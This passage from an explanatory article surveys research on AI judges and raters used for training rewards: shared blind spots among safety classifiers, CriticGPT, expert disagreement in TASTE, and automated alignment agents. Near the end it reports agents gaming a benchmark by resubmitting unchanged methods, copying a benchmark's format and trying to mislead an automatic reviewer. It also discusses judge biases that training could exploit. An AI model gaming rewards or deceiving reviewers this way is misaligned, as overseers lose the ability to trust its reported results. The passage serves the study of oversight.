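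| Jev, probability, with helpfulness rewarded on other prompts | 2%, 3% | 43%, 23% | 59%, 53% |

Training made the model safer with every judge. When the reward covered only harm and refusals, the model's ordinary answers got worse, as one would expect if nothing in the reward favoured good answers over poor ones. Rewarding helpfulness on harmless prompts reversed this for Llama. It also helped a second model, Qwen2.5 7B, but its answers still won only 44% and 47% of comparisons with those of its starting version.

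The experiment is less useful for ranking the judges. Two runs with WildGuard differed only in their random seed, but one produced a model that refused 59% of the difficult harmless requests and the other a model that refused 20%. This gap is larger than many of the gaps between judges, so a trial with one run per judge could easily mistake random variation in training for an effect of the judge.

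### Errors that AI judges share

Lee and colleagues also looked for harmful responses that Jev confidently judged safe, and found 30 among 267 that people had labelled harmful. A common way to save money is to send only a cheap judge's uncertain verdicts to a stronger judge, but these 30 would never reach the stronger one.

Other safety classifiers made many of the same mistakes. Llama Guard 3 confidently missed 15 of the 30 and WildGuard missed 16. If their errors were independent, Jev and Llama Guard 3 would have shared only about three. A panel of such judges would therefore catch fewer errors than its size suggests.

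To find out what problems remained after training, two people reviewed 200 responses from the end of two runs. In their final labels, they marked as harmful 10 responses that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-4o-mini caught none of the 10, and the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one. This is limited evidence of a blind spot in the strongest models, because there were only 10 cases and the reviewers had not initially agreed that any of them was harmful. They may be borderline cases that people also find hard to judge.

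A blind spot matters most if training pushes the model towards it, but training with Jev's probability as the reward did not do so. In the main Llama run, harmful responses that Jev confidently passed fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of all responses to harmful prompts. They made up a larger share of the remaining harm because training was faster at removing the harm Jev could detect.

When the researchers reduced the same judge's probability to a yes or no, the share rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs. The model still fulfilled fewer HarmBench requests than before training, so a developer using only that test would have missed the problem. Lee and colleagues suggest a reason for the rise. During training, the model wrote a group of eight responses to each prompt, and all eight got the same yes-or-no score in 92% of the groups on harmful prompts. The model learns nothing from such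 a group, while the few mixed groups produce very large signals.

These shares depend on a second AI judge that the researchers used to identify harm. The human review suggested that this judge greatly overstated how many harmful responses Jev had passed, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

### Critiques that help raters

A developer can also keep human raters and give them help. OpenAI's CriticGPT, which McAleese and colleagues (2024) describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, writes critiques of code. To train it, OpenAI had contractors insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The researchers therefore knew of at least one real error in each of these examples.

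CriticGPT caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless. But it sometimes reported problems that did not exist, which could mislead raters into marking down good code. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones. Making the critic search more thoroughly also made it report more false problems.

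In the lighthouse example, a good critique would point out that the answer "1861" has no source, which might prompt the rater to check it. A bad critique could claim that the range from 1870 to 1880 is wrong, which would strengthen the rater's preference for "1861".

The same trade-off appears outside code. When Jain and colleagues tested an AI fact-checker, its wrong verdicts misled people. The CriticGPT study measured only the quality of the critiques and reviews. It did not train otherwise identical chatbots on ratings made with and without critiques, so it does not show how much the better reviews would change a model.

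### Expert raters

Experts might notice errors without such help. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) tested whether a reward model can learn experts' preferences. The researchers paired items rated by the same scientist for novelty, feasibility and probability, and trained a 14-billion-parameter model to predict which the scientist rated higher. They gave more weight to pairs whose ratings were further apart. The table shows how often each model's choice matched the scientist's on new pairs, where chance is 50%.

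| Model | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on biologists' ratings | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained on social scientists' ratings | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| Skywork, a leading general reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| o4-mini with web research, as a judge | 43% | 41% | 55% |

A model can evidently score well on a general reward-model benchmark without being able to predict what scientists value. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of expertise, though, because the first two models had also trained on the same kind of task. Training on crowdworkers' ratings of the same items might have produced some of the gain. The test also measures agreement with scientists, who may be wrong about which ideas will succeed.

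Experts can disagree almost as often as they would by chance. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four researchers per proposal. When two researchers independently judged the same pair of proposals, they agreed on the better one only 53% of the time.

The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared the revised scores with those of researchers who had not been in the same discussion. Overall agreement did not improve (49%), but it rose from 59% to 68% for judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence. Among those judgements, agreement reached 83% when the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points out of five, although fewer than 20 pairs met both conditions.

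Transcripts of the discussions show some of the reasons for the disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 6% both found the text confusing. A second reading or a discussion can fix these problems. But in 23% the researchers had different expectations about what would work, and in 21% they disagreed about how to weigh importance, novelty and practicality. Hiring better-qualified raters would not remove this last kind of disagreement, which in Coyne's terms need not be an error.

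### AI judges of research proposals

Baig and colleagues used the clearest of these judgements to test AI judges. They kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Claude Fable 5, the best model, chose the same proposal as the researcher 60% of the time. The other models' rates went as low as about 41%, and none differed clearly from chance.

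The estimated figure for people is 77%. Many pairs combined proposals written for different research questions, and often no other researcher had scored both. Baig and colleagues therefore estimated agreement by drawing a score for each proposal from researchers outside the original discussion pair and checking which score was higher. The online summary of *TASTE* gives a more conventional estimate of 83%, based on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

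Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, so the researchers averaged over both orders. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question in the prompt, despite instructions not to focus on this. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs written for different questions, which, given its overall result, implies that it agreed with them on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs written for the same question. Removing the question improved models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by an average of 17 points.

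If a developer used such a judge as a reward, training could teach a model to write proposals that repeat the wording of the question, because the judge's errors are biased towards them.

The comparison with people is not quite equal, because the researchers discussed their judgements and the models did not. A reader raised this objection online, and a project member agreed that "pairs of researchers after a discussion" would describe the human side more precisely. Fable 5 improved with more reasoning, from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest. But with only 92 pairs to judge, its score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from chance.

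The online summary of *TASTE* nevertheless suggests that future models could close the gap with people, given that Fable 5 did better on pairs written for different questions.

### Failures that a test can measure

AI systems do much better when a test can show whether their work succeeded. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten failures in small open models. The failures included sycophancy, complying with jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty (answering confidently instead of admitting what the model does not know).

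Each agent read the relevant research, proposed a training method and trained the model for about 30 minutes. It then received scores on three to five benchmarks, chose its next method and repeated the process for up to 48 hours. The score for each benchmark was the share of the remaining gap that the method closed:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A rise from 40% to 55%, for example, closes a quarter of the gap. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. This discouraged methods that fixed one version of a failure but not the others. A separate check rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

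For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved the result on a benchmark they had never seen. The selected methods kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods did not eliminate the failures. In the runs Chen and colleagues used to test parts of the set-up, the full system closed only 23 to 29% of the gap for sycophancy.

None of this required new human comparisons. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The rules forbade copying answers from a stronger model, so the improvement cannot have come from imitating one. Taking the training signal from a test instead of raters changed behaviour that earlier sections linked to ratings. This does not show that ratings caused the original failures, because the new signal could correct them whatever their cause.

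Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which the researchers submitted ideas. Each researcher had up to eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing results, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The comparison is therefore better evidence that fast trial and error helps than that the agents have better judgement.

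An agent can use fast trial and error when failure is measurable. It can discard a poor method after half an hour, and a hidden benchmark can show whether an apparent success carries over to new cases. Nobody may know for months whether a research proposal was a good idea, so a person or model has to judge it in the meantime.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight AI research tasks in which they designed experiments and drew conclusions from the outcomes, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. The best human expert attempts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing power as Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, to reach the same scores (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Claude Opus 5.5 could learn from each outcome, whereas a model choosing between two proposals in *TASTE* never finds out whether either would have worked.

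When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise a single benchmark, the gains did not carry over to other tests. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, agents imitated a benchmark's format in the training data or tried to mislead the automatic reviewer.

People still have to choose what to measure. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues that automating such tasks would give researchers more time to decide which measures matter and to study problems that are hard to quantify.

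In an early test on a much larger model, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version. Llama 2-Chat's developers had used more than 1.4 million human comparisons. The two amounts of data didn't accomplish the same thing, because the audit covered only ten failures and the unfinished model had already received some safety-related training. The method also depends on having an audit, so the agents may have no score to improve if a failure is new or appears only after days of independent work.
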